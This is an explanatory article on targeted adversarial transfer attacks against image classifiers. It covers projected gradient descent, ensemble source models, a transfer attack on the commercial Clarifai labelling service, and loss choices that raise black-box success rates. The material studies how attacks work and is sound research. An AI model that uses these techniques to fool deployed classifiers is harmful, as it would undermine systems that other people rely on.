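# Why targeted adversarial examples transfer to black-box image classifiers

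## What targeted transfer is, and the two explanations of it

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, although a person still sees what it shows. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses in advance which wrong class the classifier should output, called the target class. The attacker computes the alteration on a network whose parameters are known. In targeted transfer, a second network, whose parameters the attacker never saw, also assigns some of the altered pictures to the target class.

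Targeted transfer is surprising because the two networks have different parameters and often different architectures, and the attacker fitted the alteration to only one of them. Researchers have mostly offered one of two explanations. The first is that separately trained networks may have nearly the same boundaries between classes, so an alteration that moves an image across one network's boundary also moves it across the other's. The second is that the alteration may contain patterns that really do go with the target class in ordinary photographs, which any competent classifier will respond to. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) lists both explanations, along with research that only examines which properties of a network make transfer more likely.

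### The attack on one photograph

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) altered a photograph of a pug so that neural networks would classify it as "sea lion". The networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They then sent the altered photograph to Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service, without knowing anything about its networks or training data. Clarifai had given the original photograph labels such as "pug" and "purebred", but it labelled the altered one "sea seal", "ocean", "head", "sea" and "cute". Most of their attempts on Clarifai were less successful.

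To a classifier the pug is a list of numbers, which we can call $x$. At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, there are 150,528 of them. The network turns this list into 1,000 scores, one per class. These scores are the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{1000}$, and a fixed formula turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

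The network predicts the class with the highest logit, which also has the highest probability. The decision boundary is the surface in the space of all possible images where the prediction changes from one class to another.

The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, one small number for each colour value. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ caps its size. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, give 16/255 as common practice, which means that no colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, may move by more than 16 levels. (Liu and colleagues set no such cap and reported the typical size of the change instead, so their figures do not compare directly with later ones.)

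The fully known network is the source model, $f_s$, and the network under attack is the black-box model, $f_b$. Many papers call them the surrogate and the victim. With $t$ for the target class, the targeted attack is a minimisation on the source model alone:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_s(x+\delta),\, t\big), \qquad L = -\log p_t$$

The loss $L$ is large when the source model gives the target class a low probability and close to zero when that probability is near 1. If the target class is "sea lion", a probability of 0.001 gives a loss of about 6.9, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1. The formula does not include the black-box model $f_b$. The attack has transferred if $f_b$ also gives $x+\delta^*$ the class $t$. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) adds two conditions,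 that the source model classified the original photograph correctly and that the attack worked on the source model. The targeted success rate is the share of adversarial examples that the black-box model assigns to the target class.

The usual way to carry out the minimisation is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that uses gradients only. Each round computes a new image from the last one:

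$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{k} - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\, \nabla_x L\big(f_s(x^{k}), t\big)\Big)$$

For example, the budget allows a red value of 120 in the pug image to change to anything from 104 to 136.

1. The attacker runs the current image through the source model and computes the loss for "sea lion".
2. The attacker computes the gradient of that loss with respect to every colour value. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the network's weights; here the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. For our red value the gradient tells whether a slightly higher number would raise or lower the loss.
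3. The attacker keeps only the sign of the gradient and moves the value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss. With the step of 1.6 levels that Wang and colleagues use, 120 becomes 118.4 or 121.6.
4. The projection $\Pi$ moves any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. Then the next round starts from the new image.

An untargeted attack, which aims for any mistake, differs only in step 3, where it increases the loss of the true class instead of decreasing the loss of a chosen one. Some attackers start from the photograph itself. Mądry and colleagues start from random points within the budget and run the procedure many times to check that the result does not depend on the starting point.

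Wang and colleagues run 10 rounds for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. Ten steps of 1.6 levels can use the full budget of 16, so a targeted attack spends nearly all of its rounds rearranging the perturbation within the permitted range. *Everywhere Attack* (2025), citing earlier work by Zhao, Liu and Larson, likewise reports that targeted attacks need far more rounds to converge.

### One class out of a thousand

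The attacker causes an error on the pug if just one inequality holds, with some other class getting a higher logit than "pug". Getting "sea lion" requires 999 inequalities to hold at once, because the sea lion logit has to exceed that of every other class. For targeted transfer, all 999 must hold in a network where the attacker cannot check any of them.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests how rare any particular class is in the image space around a photograph. They took a two-dimensional slice of image space containing a picture of an anemone fish. One axis followed the gradient of VGG-16, one of their five networks, and the other was random. They then recorded the class each network gave at every point. The slice contained 9 classes for one network and no more than 21 for any of them, so at least 979 of the 1,000 classes were absent for each network. This is only one slice through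 one photograph, and a 300-round attack isn't confined to a slice, so the count bears mainly on attacks that take a single large step along one line. Liu and colleagues found that those attacks mostly failed to produce the target class even on the source model, however large the distortion.

Even with only ten classes, adversarial examples transfer one particular error less often than they transfer any error. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, trained 101 networks on photographs from the ten-class collection CIFAR-10, varying only the random starting weights. Adversarial examples computed on one network misled the others 36% of the time on average and produced the same wrong class 23% of the time. On handwritten digits the figures were 8% and 2%. These rates are probably low because the attack leaves its images just past the source model's boundary.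 Their formal definition of targeted transfer is also looser than the one above, since it requires only that the two networks give the same wrong class, whether or not anybody chose that class in advance.

With 1,000 classes, a black-box model that picked its wrong answers at random would output "sea lion" in about one of every 999 errors. Untargeted transfer could occur simply because the perturbation spoils the evidence for "pug" and another class then scores highest. That would not explain why "sea lion" scores highest in two networks. The first ImageNet tests found that targeted transfer is rare when the attacker uses a single source model, but better attacks achieve it far too often for chance, so it is more useful than untargeted transfer for finding the cause.

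### Borders in the same place, or patterns of the class

Liu and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples transfer because the decision boundaries of different networks align. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues made this explanation measurable. They compared how far an image must move in a fixed direction before each model's prediction changes. The difference between the source model's distance and the black-box model's distance is the gap between their boundaries in that direction. If the source model's prediction changes at a distance of 2 and the black-box model's at 2.3, a perturbation of length 5 in that direction will normally take the image past both boundaries.

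Their paper deals only with untargeted attacks. Extending the idea to the pug takes a stronger assumption. "Pug" must end at the same place in both networks, and the "sea lion" region must also lie in the same place in both.

The feature explanation comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They begin with definitions, for two classes coded $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. A feature is useful if it goes with the right label on average:

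$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is a robust feature if it stays useful after the worst perturbation that the budget allows, with $\Delta(x)$ for the set of allowed perturbations:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose the outline of flippers scores 0.8 on the first measure, and no perturbation within the budget can shift it by more than 0.1. Its worst case is 0.7, so it is robust. Now suppose a faint speckle in the fur scores 0.3, and an attacker can shift it by 2 within the budget. Its worst case is −1.7, so the attacker can turn it into evidence for the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards the network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not the feature is robust.

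This would explain transfer, because the speckle is a property of photographs of sea lions. Two networks trained on such photographs are likely to learn it separately, so a perturbation that adds the speckle to a pug will move both of them towards "sea lion". Ilyas and colleagues allow that some adversarial examples may instead be adversarial bugs, which exploit a quirk of one trained network and correspond to nothing in the data. On the feature explanation, those should not transfer. They also concede that their formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature includes some strange cases. For instance, a useful robust feature mixed with a useless fragile one would count as useful and non-robust.

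### Three things that "semantics" can mean

People often describe the feature explanation by saying that the perturbation carries the *semantics* of the target class. "Semantics" has at least three meanings here, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The simplest idea is that the perturbation contains something a person could recognise, such as a whisker or a flipper. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses "semantically meaningful" in this sense, to mean high-level visual concepts rather than local textures and background cues.

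The explanation from Ilyas and colleagues requires much less than that. Their non-robust features predict the class in real photographs, but people cannot recognize them. A perturbation could contain many features that predict "sea lion" and still look like static. Seeing only noise in a perturbation therefore refutes the claim about visible patterns, but doesn't show that the perturbation has no semantics.

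The remaining idea, from *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), is that transfer comes from overlaps in networks' internal representations. The paper gives the example of ResNet-18, which computes 1,000 logits from only 512 internal numbers. Each logit measures how far those numbers point in a direction assigned to its class. A 512-dimensional space has no room for 1,000 directions all at right angles, so the directions overlap, and a change that raises one logit also shifts others. On this account, an attack that exploits these overlaps transfers because networks trained on similar data develop similar overlaps. In small artificial tasks, where the researchers could control the overlaps, transfer rates rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' internal geometry became more alike.

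This is an alternative to the statistical explanation, although Stevinson and colleagues present it as a complement to existing accounts. If overlap causes transfer, a perturbation could raise the sea lion logit in both networks through inputs unrelated to sea lions. Similar representations also need not be interchangeable. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that perturbations of the image transferred between classifiers, while perturbations applied directly to a hidden layer's activations hardly did. So two networks can respond alike to the same pixels even though their activations do not correspond one to one.

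### Why all transfer is boundary crossing

Katzir and Elovici argue that decision boundaries alone determine transfer, and they offer a short proof. Let $x$ be the original image and $x'$ the adversarial one. The adversarial image fools the source model $f_s$, meaning $f_s(x') \ne f_s(x)$, exactly when the two images lie on opposite sides of one of that model's boundaries. The same holds for the black-box model $f_b$. Transfer therefore depends only on where the black-box model's boundaries lie relative to $x$ and $x'$.

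Others had raised two objections to boundary similarity. If two networks had similar boundaries, they should agree on the wrong class too, yet targeted and untargeted transfer rates differ. Similarity is also symmetric, yet attacks transfer from network A to network B at a different rate than from B to A. Katzir and Elovici answer that both objections concern overall similarity, whereas their proof concerns one pair of images at a time. Two networks can have similar boundaries around the pug but not around the anemone fish.

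The answer is fair and the proof is correct, but it settles very little. A decision boundary is by definition where the prediction changes, so saying that both networks changed their prediction is the same as saying that both have a boundary between $x$ and $x'$. The proof would also hold if the perturbation were an accurate small drawing of a sea lion.

We still need to explain why the boundaries agree *in that direction*. Katzir and Elovici attribute boundaries to the training data, the learning algorithm and the random starting weights. Two networks with different architectures and starting weights still share the data, or at least data of the same kind. The feature explanation is a specific proposal about what in the data makes the boundaries agree, so both explanations can be true of the same image.

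The boundary explanation is a rival only in a version stronger than what the proof establishes. In this version, the boundaries lie close together in general, including in directions unrelated to any class, and this closeness is enough for transfer, whatever the perturbation consists of. Tramèr and colleagues do argue for closeness in arbitrary directions. The predictions below are for this stronger version.

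### Four places where the predictions come apart

One way to test the two explanations is to show a network the perturbation alone, amplified, on a plain grey background instead of the pug photograph. If the perturbation contains patterns of the target class, networks should tend to classify it as "sea lion", including networks that weren't used to compute it. Adding the same perturbation to other photographs should also push their classifications towards "sea lion". On the boundary explanation, the perturbation is only a displacement from this pug to a nearby sea lion region, and there is no reason why the same displacement from a grey square should end up in one. But some patterns might work only in combination with a real photograph, so a failure would be weaker evidence against the feature explanation than a success would be against the boundary explanation.

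If the black-box model has no "sea lion" class, it has no sea lion boundary that could coincide with the source model's, so the boundary explanation gives no reason to expect any particular wrong answer. Under the feature explanation, the model should choose whichever available class shares the most patterns with sea lions, such as "seal". One could extend the boundary explanation by saying that the boundaries of related classes also coincide, but that adopts the feature explanation, since those boundaries are related because the classes' photographs share patterns.

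Ilyas and colleagues designed the third test. The experimenter perturbs a large number of photographs, each towards some target class, and labels each with its target class, so that the altered pug goes into the training set as a sea lion. To a person, the whole set looks mislabelled. The experimenter then trains a new network on this set and tests it on unaltered photographs with their true labels. If the feature explanation is right, the new network should do clearly better than chance, because the perturbations contain features that go with the same labels in real photographs, and nothing else in the training set does. If a perturbation only moved an image across a border between classes, it would teach the new network nothing about real sea lions, and accuracy should stay around chance. The experimenter can also assign the target classes by a fixed rule, so that every dog becomes, say,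 a cat. The visible content of the training set then consistently matches the wrong label, and a network that learned only from what people can see should do worse than chance.

The last test changes the source model. Adversarial training makes a network more robust by attacking it while it learns. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimisation over the network's parameters $\theta$, with a maximisation inside:

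$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part is an untargeted attack by projected gradient descent, and the outer part is ordinary training on the resulting images. A network trained this way can rely much less on non-robust features, because the inner attack keeps altering them to cause errors. An attacker who uses it as the source model therefore needs more robust patterns to get an image classified as "sea lion". *Defense That Attacks* argues that many networks share such patterns, so the perturbations should transfer better. The feature explanation also implies that a little robustness in the source model may help more than a lot, because ordinary black-box models use non-robust features as well, and perturbations made on a very robust source model no longer contain them.

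The boundary explanation's prediction here depends on whether adversarial training moves the boundaries, a question that Tramèr and colleagues raised themselves. If it moves them, a robust source model and an ordinary black-box model agree less about where classes end, and transfer should fall. If it leaves them roughly in place, transfer should stay about the same. The explanation could also accommodate a rise, because a robust network's boundary may lie farther from the photograph, so that an image which has crossed it is already well past an ordinary network's boundary. That would account for more untargeted transfer but not for more targeted transfer to "sea lion", because going farther past the edge of "pug" does not determine which of the other 999 regions the image ends up in.

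## One source model or four: the first ImageNet test

Early researchers measured transfer mostly on small datasets such as CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. Liu and colleagues tested it on ImageNet in 2016. They say they were also the first to study whether other models assign the attacker's chosen class to an image, rather than just misclassifying it.

The test used five pretrained networks, which were ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. All five classified each of the 100 test photographs correctly, so each percentage point below represents one photograph. The researchers chose target classes by hand to be far in meaning from the true ones, such as a window screen for a viaduct and a rose hip for a dog sled. If the target for a pug had been a French bulldog, two networks might have agreed on it simply because both confuse the breeds.

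The attack ran for 100 rounds with Adam, a variant of gradient descent. Liu and colleagues measured the size of the perturbation afterwards, as the root mean square deviation over all $N$ colour values:

$$d(x', x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

With one source model, the perturbation was about 23 levels out of 255. Today's common budget would cap it at 16, so a tight budget can't explain the paper's findings.

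Every one of these images got its target class from the source model. On the other four networks, the targeted success rate was between 0% and 4%, and it averages 1.6% over the twenty pairs of networks. An untargeted attack of the same size, also from a single source model, caused errors on 61% to 95% of the images. So the perturbations from one network were quite good at destroying the right answer elsewhere and nearly useless at installing a particular wrong one. (Random noise never produced the target class at all.)

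Neither explanation easily accounts for this result. The attack kept going until its loss stopped falling, so the images should lie well inside the source model's region for the target class, not just past its edge. If networks placed such regions in nearly the same positions, far more than 1.6% of the images should also have landed in the black-box model's region. But if the perturbation consisted mainly of patterns that any competent classifier uses, the other networks should have responded to them. The feature explanation therefore requires that most of a single-source perturbation be adversarial bug and only a small part be patterns of the class. Making one perturbation work on several networks at once can test this, because it leaves less room for the quirks of any one network.

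### Four source models at once

Liu and colleagues did this for a different reason: they guessed that an image which fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They attacked four of the five networks together and kept the fifth as the black-box model. With $p_t^{(i)}$ for the probability that source model $i$ gives the target class, the ensemble attack minimises

$$-\log\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_t^{(i)}(x')\Big)$$

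In each round they computed one Adam step per network, added the four steps together and applied the sum to the image.

| Black-box model | Targeted success from one source model | From the other four together | Target class among the five highest, from the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0–3% | 46% | 86% |
| ResNet-101 | 1–2% | 43% | 88% |
| ResNet-152 | 1–4% | 38% | 87% |
| VGG-16 | 1–2% | 24% | 51% |
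| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 32% |

The ensemble images were also more distorted than the single-source images, at about 30 levels against 23, which could have explained their higher success rate. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the single-source attack with a larger step, so that its images reached about 31 levels. The targeted success rate stayed between 0% and 5%, with an average of 1.5%, so the extra distortion alone does not account for the difference.

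Targeted examples transfer more often to the three ResNets than to the other two models, probably because each ResNet had two closely related networks among its source models. That can't explain the bottom two rows, though. GoogLeNet had no related network in its ensemble, yet its rate rose from 1% to 11%. If its wrong answers were random, they would match the target label about 0.1% of the time.

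The top-five rates in the last column are arguably more informative than the headline rates. With ensemble images, the target class was in the held-out ResNets' top five in 86% to 88% of cases, while single-source images never exceeded 11%. The ensemble perturbation usually raises the target class's rank a long way in a network it was not fitted to, but another class often still ranks first.

Even on its own source models, the attack's success rates ranged from 63% to 99%. This is because the attack averages the networks' probabilities before computing the loss. If three networks give the target class a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average is 0.745 and the loss is only 0.29, so fooling the fourth network as well would reduce the loss very little. Averaging the four losses instead, as later attacks often do, would give a loss of 1.16.

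### The test on Clarifai

The pug was one of 200 targeted images that Liu and colleagues sent to Clarifai. They had computed 100 of them on VGG-16 alone and the other 100 on the ensemble without ResNet-152. Clarifai returned labels unrelated to the true content for 57% of the VGG-16 images and 76% of the ensemble images. It returned labels close to the target class for 2% and 18%, respectively.

Clarifai does not use ImageNet's list of classes, so the researchers could not count exact matches and had to judge how close its labels were to the target class. Some were clearly close. For a dog sled meant to become a rose hip, Clarifai returned "cherry", "branch", "fruit", "food" and "season", and for a rose hip meant to become a stupa (a Buddhist monument), its labels included "Buddha" and "temple". The mongoose meant to become a swimsuit was a clear failure, labelled "motley", "shape", "horizontal",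 "abstract" and "bright". The broccoli meant to become a hamster got "animal" but also "bird", which a lenient judge might count as a success.

I would not rely on the 18% as an absolute figure, because the results were judged by eye without blinded raters. The comparison with 2% is more reliable, since the same people judged both groups. However, the ensemble images were more distorted, and the check on distortion covered only the five ImageNet networks. Heavier distortion might explain more wrong labels in general, but it is hard to see how it would explain "cherry" for a rose hip.

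Testing a network with a different label set helps distinguish the two explanations, because only the feature explanation predicts that the network will choose a class related to the target.

### Gradients at right angles, boundaries in line

Liu and colleagues then tried to find out why adversarial examples transfer between models, and found two results that seem to contradict each other.

They first compared gradients. For each photograph and each pair of networks, they computed the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The averages lay between 0.01 and 0.04. They concluded that the gradients of different networks are almost orthogonal, which is correct, but a small positive average for every pair suggests that the networks have a little in common. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions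 typically have a cosine of about 0.003, as often negative as positive. Real gradients concentrate on some parts of the picture, which makes larger chance values more likely, but these should still average out over 100 photographs. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) cautions that a cosine over the full gradient counts every pixel, even though networks built for robustness hardly react to many of them.

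The second finding came from the slice of image space around the anemone fish. The region where the fish was classified correctly had nearly the same outline for all five networks. Each network also misclassified the image after a smaller change along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction, so the gradient was effective against the other networks too. The first wrong class along the gradient was "orange" for all three ResNets. Farther out, the networks disagreed about the class, and even the ResNets differed from each other.

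These outlines show only where "anemone fish" ends, so they are relevant only to untargeted transfer. The small number of classes in the slice is relevant to targeted attacks, but only those that take a single large step. Such an attack reached the target class on about 1% of images, even when Liu and colleagues aimed it at four networks together.

Another slice through the same photograph shows targeted transfer. One axis ran from the photograph to a targeted example computed on every network except ResNet-101, and the other was again random. The target-class regions of the four source models lined up well, as expected, because the attack had searched for a point that all four would assign to the target class. ResNet-101, which was not used in the search, also had a target-class region there, with almost the same centre but much smaller. So targeted transfer succeeded narrowly for this one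 photograph, but the slice does not explain why ResNet-101 has that region.

When untargeted attacks computed on VGG-16 caused two networks to misclassify the same image, the networks chose the same wrong class in 13% to 40% of cases. A few wrong classes were common across all the networks, especially "jigsaw puzzle", which accounted for 7% to 15% of the images. But if the networks' errors were independent and had those class frequencies, they would match only about 2% of the time. The networks therefore share some tendency to misclassify a given image as the same wrong class, even when the attack has no target class.

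### How both findings can be true

A made-up example shows how nearly orthogonal gradients can go together with matching boundaries. The numbers are an illustration, and nobody measured them.

Suppose that the gradient of every network, taken for the score of the target class, is a sum of two parts. The first part, $s$, is the same for all networks and has length 1. The second part, $r_i$, belongs to network $i$ alone and has length 3. All the private parts are at right angles to each other and to $s$. Each gradient then has length $\sqrt{1 + 9} = 3.16$, and two different networks have the cosine

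$$\frac{(s + r_1)\cdot(s + r_2)}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = \frac{1}{10} = 0.1$$

which corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees. Now average the gradients of $n$ networks. The shared part stays at length 1, while the private parts point in different directions and shrink to a combined length of $3/\sqrt{n}$. The cosine between the average and the shared part is therefore

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 9/n}}$$

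To get from gradients to boundaries, suppose also that the scores change in straight lines and that every network outputs the target class once its score has risen by 5. Along the shared direction, every network then has its boundary at a distance of exactly 5, although their gradients are nearly at right angles. An attacker who doesn't know the shared direction has to follow the average of the source models' gradients:

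| Source models averaged | Cosine with the shared part | Distance at which the source models give the target class | Distance at which a held-out model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 1.6 | 15.8 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 2.8 | 9.0 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 4.0 | 6.3 |

With one source model, the attacker must perturb the image ten times as far to change the held-out model's output as to change the source model's. The ratio falls to about three with four source models. Changing the source models' outputs also takes a larger perturbation, because the attack can exploit features specific to each network less.

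The same arithmetic shows how transfer can differ by direction even though the cosine similarity between two gradients is symmetric. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, found that untargeted examples from the network DenseNet-121 fooled a VGG network 58.7% of the time, while examples from the VGG network fooled DenseNet-121 15.9% of the time. Suppose two networks' gradients have a shared part of length 1, and the first also has a private part of length 1 and the second a private part of length 3. A unit step along the first network's gradient raises the second's score by 0.71, but a unit step along the second's gradient raises the first's by only 0.32.

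Wu and colleagues also found that an attacker can do some of the averaging with a single network. Their examples transferred better when they averaged the network's gradient over many slightly jittered copies of the photograph. Small-scale variation in the gradient around each image therefore seems to be part of what is specific to a network.

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested the averaging more directly in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*. They attacked 200 photographs separately on 270 ImageNet networks, averaged the finished perturbations and rescaled the result so that every colour value moved by about 5 levels. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the original photographs correctly. Perturbations of that size from a single ResNet-50 reduced this to 63.3%, and the averaged perturbations reduced it to 13.2%, even though that ResNet-50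 was one of the four test networks. Because the perturbations were the same size, the gain must come from their direction. However, these attacks were untargeted.

The example is simplified. It puts the other networks' boundaries ten times farther away than VGG-16's along VGG-16's gradient, but in the slice around the anemone fish they lay at similar distances. It also implies that one big step along the average of four gradients should work reasonably well, but in the targeted case that failed almost completely. Real scores do not change linearly, and Liu and colleagues saw the gradient turn sharply as the image moved away from the photograph. The example is best read as one round of an attack that recomputes its gradients in every round.

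The arithmetic is the same whether the shared part is a pattern found in real photographs of the target class or a side effect, unrelated to sea lions, of how networks of this kind arrange their classes.

### From four networks to sixty-four

If a shared part exists, larger ensembles should keep helping, and the perturbation should increasingly resemble that part. For years hardly anyone tried larger ensembles, because each extra network requires more computation. As late as 2025, *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* treated four source models as customary, though it drew on a pool of twenty. To reduce computation, Wang and colleagues recommend making many variants of a few base networks instead of using many different ones.

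The largest test on classifiers comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. (The first author is Chuan Liu; Yanpei Liu led the 2016 test.) They collected 64 networks of more than twenty designs and attacked random subsets of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. The budget was 8/255, half the usual one. They took 100 photographs and five target classes (cat, car, ship, deer and bird), and tested the results on seven networks that were not in the pool. The targeted success rate rose with the logarithm of the number $T$ of source models:

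$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

Each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points, so going from 4 networks to 64 adds twice as much as going from 1 to 4. The fit is decent, with a typical error of about five or six percentage points, though results for small ensembles varied a lot with the choice of networks. The trend can't continue past 100%. In a comparison of attack methods, the paper's preferred method reached 58% to 79% for "car" and "ship" on three of the black-box models. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of 2016, because the optimiser is much better and the target classes were not chosen to be far from each photograph in meaning.

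A larger random subset is also more likely to include a model closely related to the black-box model. This might inflate the result for ResNeXt, which is based on ResNet. It is less of a concern for Swin, which has a rather different design. The rates for Swin were 65% and 62%.

When Chuan Liu's team simply averaged the gradients, the average shrank towards zero as the ensemble approached 30 networks, and the attack stalled. They conjecture that the gradients of ordinary networks lack meaning and point in random directions. Taken literally, this means the gradients have no shared part, because in the example above the shared part keeps the average from shrinking below length 1. But the team took this measurement after ten rounds of attack, and the gradient of an average loss also vanishes at any low point of that loss, good or bad. Plain averaging also kept improving with extra networks,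 though less, which is hard to explain if the networks have nothing in common.

To address this, they used a method from *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The attack takes a small step on each network in turn, starting each step from the image the last one produced, and then takes one larger step in their combined direction. To a first approximation, this favours images where the networks' gradients agree. The method also steers the attack towards regions where the loss is flat, so that the loss stays low on a held-out network whose minimum is slightly elsewhere.

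Attacks do seem to succeed more often as their perturbations become more recognisable. Chuan Liu and colleagues show perturbations from ensembles of increasing size, and those from larger ensembles look more like the target class. With all 64 networks and a budget of 64/255, the altered photographs have cat fur, tyres, cargo on the ships, antlers and feathers. Nobody asked independent people to identify the patterns, so the evidence for the trend is a selection of pictures and the researchers' own reading of them. The perturbations from 64 networks also worked against defences, raising success by more than 30 percentage points against DiffPure, which cleans an image with a generative model before classifying it, and by more than 20 against adversarially trained networks.

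Both trends follow ensemble size, and the experiment did not vary legibility at a fixed ensemble size. The visible antlers might therefore accompany the transferable part of the perturbation without causing the change in the black-box model's output. A perturbation of 64/255, a quarter of the full range, also comes close to painting a new picture, as Chuan Liu's team acknowledge. Still, the attack used no photograph of a deer and no instruction to draw one. It only searched for changes that all 64 classifiers would score as "deer", and the resulting perturbation contained antlers. We would expect this under the feature explanation, but not if the classifiers' boundaries merely happened to lie close together.

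## Better optimisation, and how often targeted examples transfer today

The low single-source rates of 2016 may be due as much to the attack as to the networks. Many different perturbations within the budget will make the source model output "sea lion". A weak search may find one that works only on the source model and miss another that would have worked on the black-box model too.

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found that much of the difficulty did come from the search. With ResNet-50 as the only source model and a perturbation cap of 16 levels, their attack made VGG-16 predict the target class for 62.7% of images. Liu and colleagues' 2016 rate for VGG-16 was 1% or 2%, with larger perturbations. The comparison is rough because the 2016 study chose target classes far in meaning from the photograph. The improved attack resizes the image at random in every round,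 runs for 300 rounds instead of the usual 20 or fewer, and uses a different loss.

### What the loss pushes on

The usual loss, $-\log p_t$, is called cross-entropy. Written in terms of the logits, the loss and its derivative with respect to the target logit are

$$L = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = -(1 - p_t)$$

The push on the sea lion logit is therefore one minus the sea lion probability. It falls from 0.5 when the source model gives "sea lion" a probability of 0.5 to 0.01 when that probability is 0.99. The source model reaches 0.99 early in a long attack, so most of the 300 rounds would add little. Zhao and colleagues replaced this loss with the negative target logit, $L = -z_t$, whose derivative with respect to $z_t$ is −1 regardless of the source model's confidence.

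The shrinking push can't be the whole reason why the logit loss works better, because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient. The full gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_t)\Big[\nabla_x z_t - \sum_{j \ne t} \frac{p_j}{1-p_t}\, \nabla_x z_j\Big]$$

The factor in front changes the length of the gradient, which is discarded when the attack takes the sign. The attack also uses momentum, a running sum of past gradients, but it rescales each gradient to a fixed size before adding it. The shrinking therefore matters only when the probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1 and the push on the sea lion logit becomes zero.

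Before that point, the two losses differ in the direction, which the square brackets give. With cross-entropy, the weights on the other classes add up to one. Suppose the target, "sea lion", has a probability of 0.99 and "pug" has 0.009 of the remaining 0.01. "Pug" then gets a weight of 0.9, so the attack pushes the pug logit down nearly as strongly as it pushes the sea lion logit up. With the logit loss, the attack only pushes the sea lion logit up.

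An earlier version of the paper contains evidence that the direction matters. Zhao and colleagues tried the C&W loss, which compares the target logit with the logits of other classes and has no factor of $1-p_t$. With ResNet-50 as the source model, it did 20% worse on average than the plain logit loss. They suggest that suppressing the other classes is unnecessary and limits how high the target logit gets.

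The boundary explanation does not easily account for why images made with the plain logit loss transfer better than those made with a loss that compares logits. Two classes have equal logits at their decision boundary, so a loss that compares logits tracks how far the image has gone past the boundary, while the plain logit loss does not. The feature explanation fits this result more easily. Adding more evidence for "sea lion" should help on any network, but the classes that compete with "sea lion" on ResNet-50 may not be the ones that compete with it on VGG-16.

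### What the extra rounds added

Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 photographs that came with preassigned target classes. These are their targeted success rates with ResNet-50 as the source model:

| Black-box model | Cross-entropy, 20 rounds | Cross-entropy, 300 rounds | Logit loss, 20 rounds | Logit loss, 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 26.9% | 42.6% | 29.3% | 72.5% |
| VGG-16 | 17.3% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 62.7% |
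| Inception-v3 | 2.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 9.4% |

After 20 rounds the two losses give fairly close results, which helps explain why earlier researchers overlooked the better one. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reports similar cross-entropy figures of 44.9%, 30.5% and 3.9% for the same three pairs. Its method, which fine-tunes the adversarial example and averages during fine-tuning, raises them to 66.3%, 60.2% and 13.6%.

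More rounds alone are not enough. The 2016 attack ran for 100 rounds and still almost never transferred from a single source model. When Zhao and colleagues tested each addition to the basic attack separately, random resizing with padding produced substantial targeted transfer. Momentum, or smoothing the gradient to imitate small shifts of the image, left the rates about as low as before. They suspect that resizing works because it changes at random each round, so the perturbation cannot fit one fixed view of the source model.

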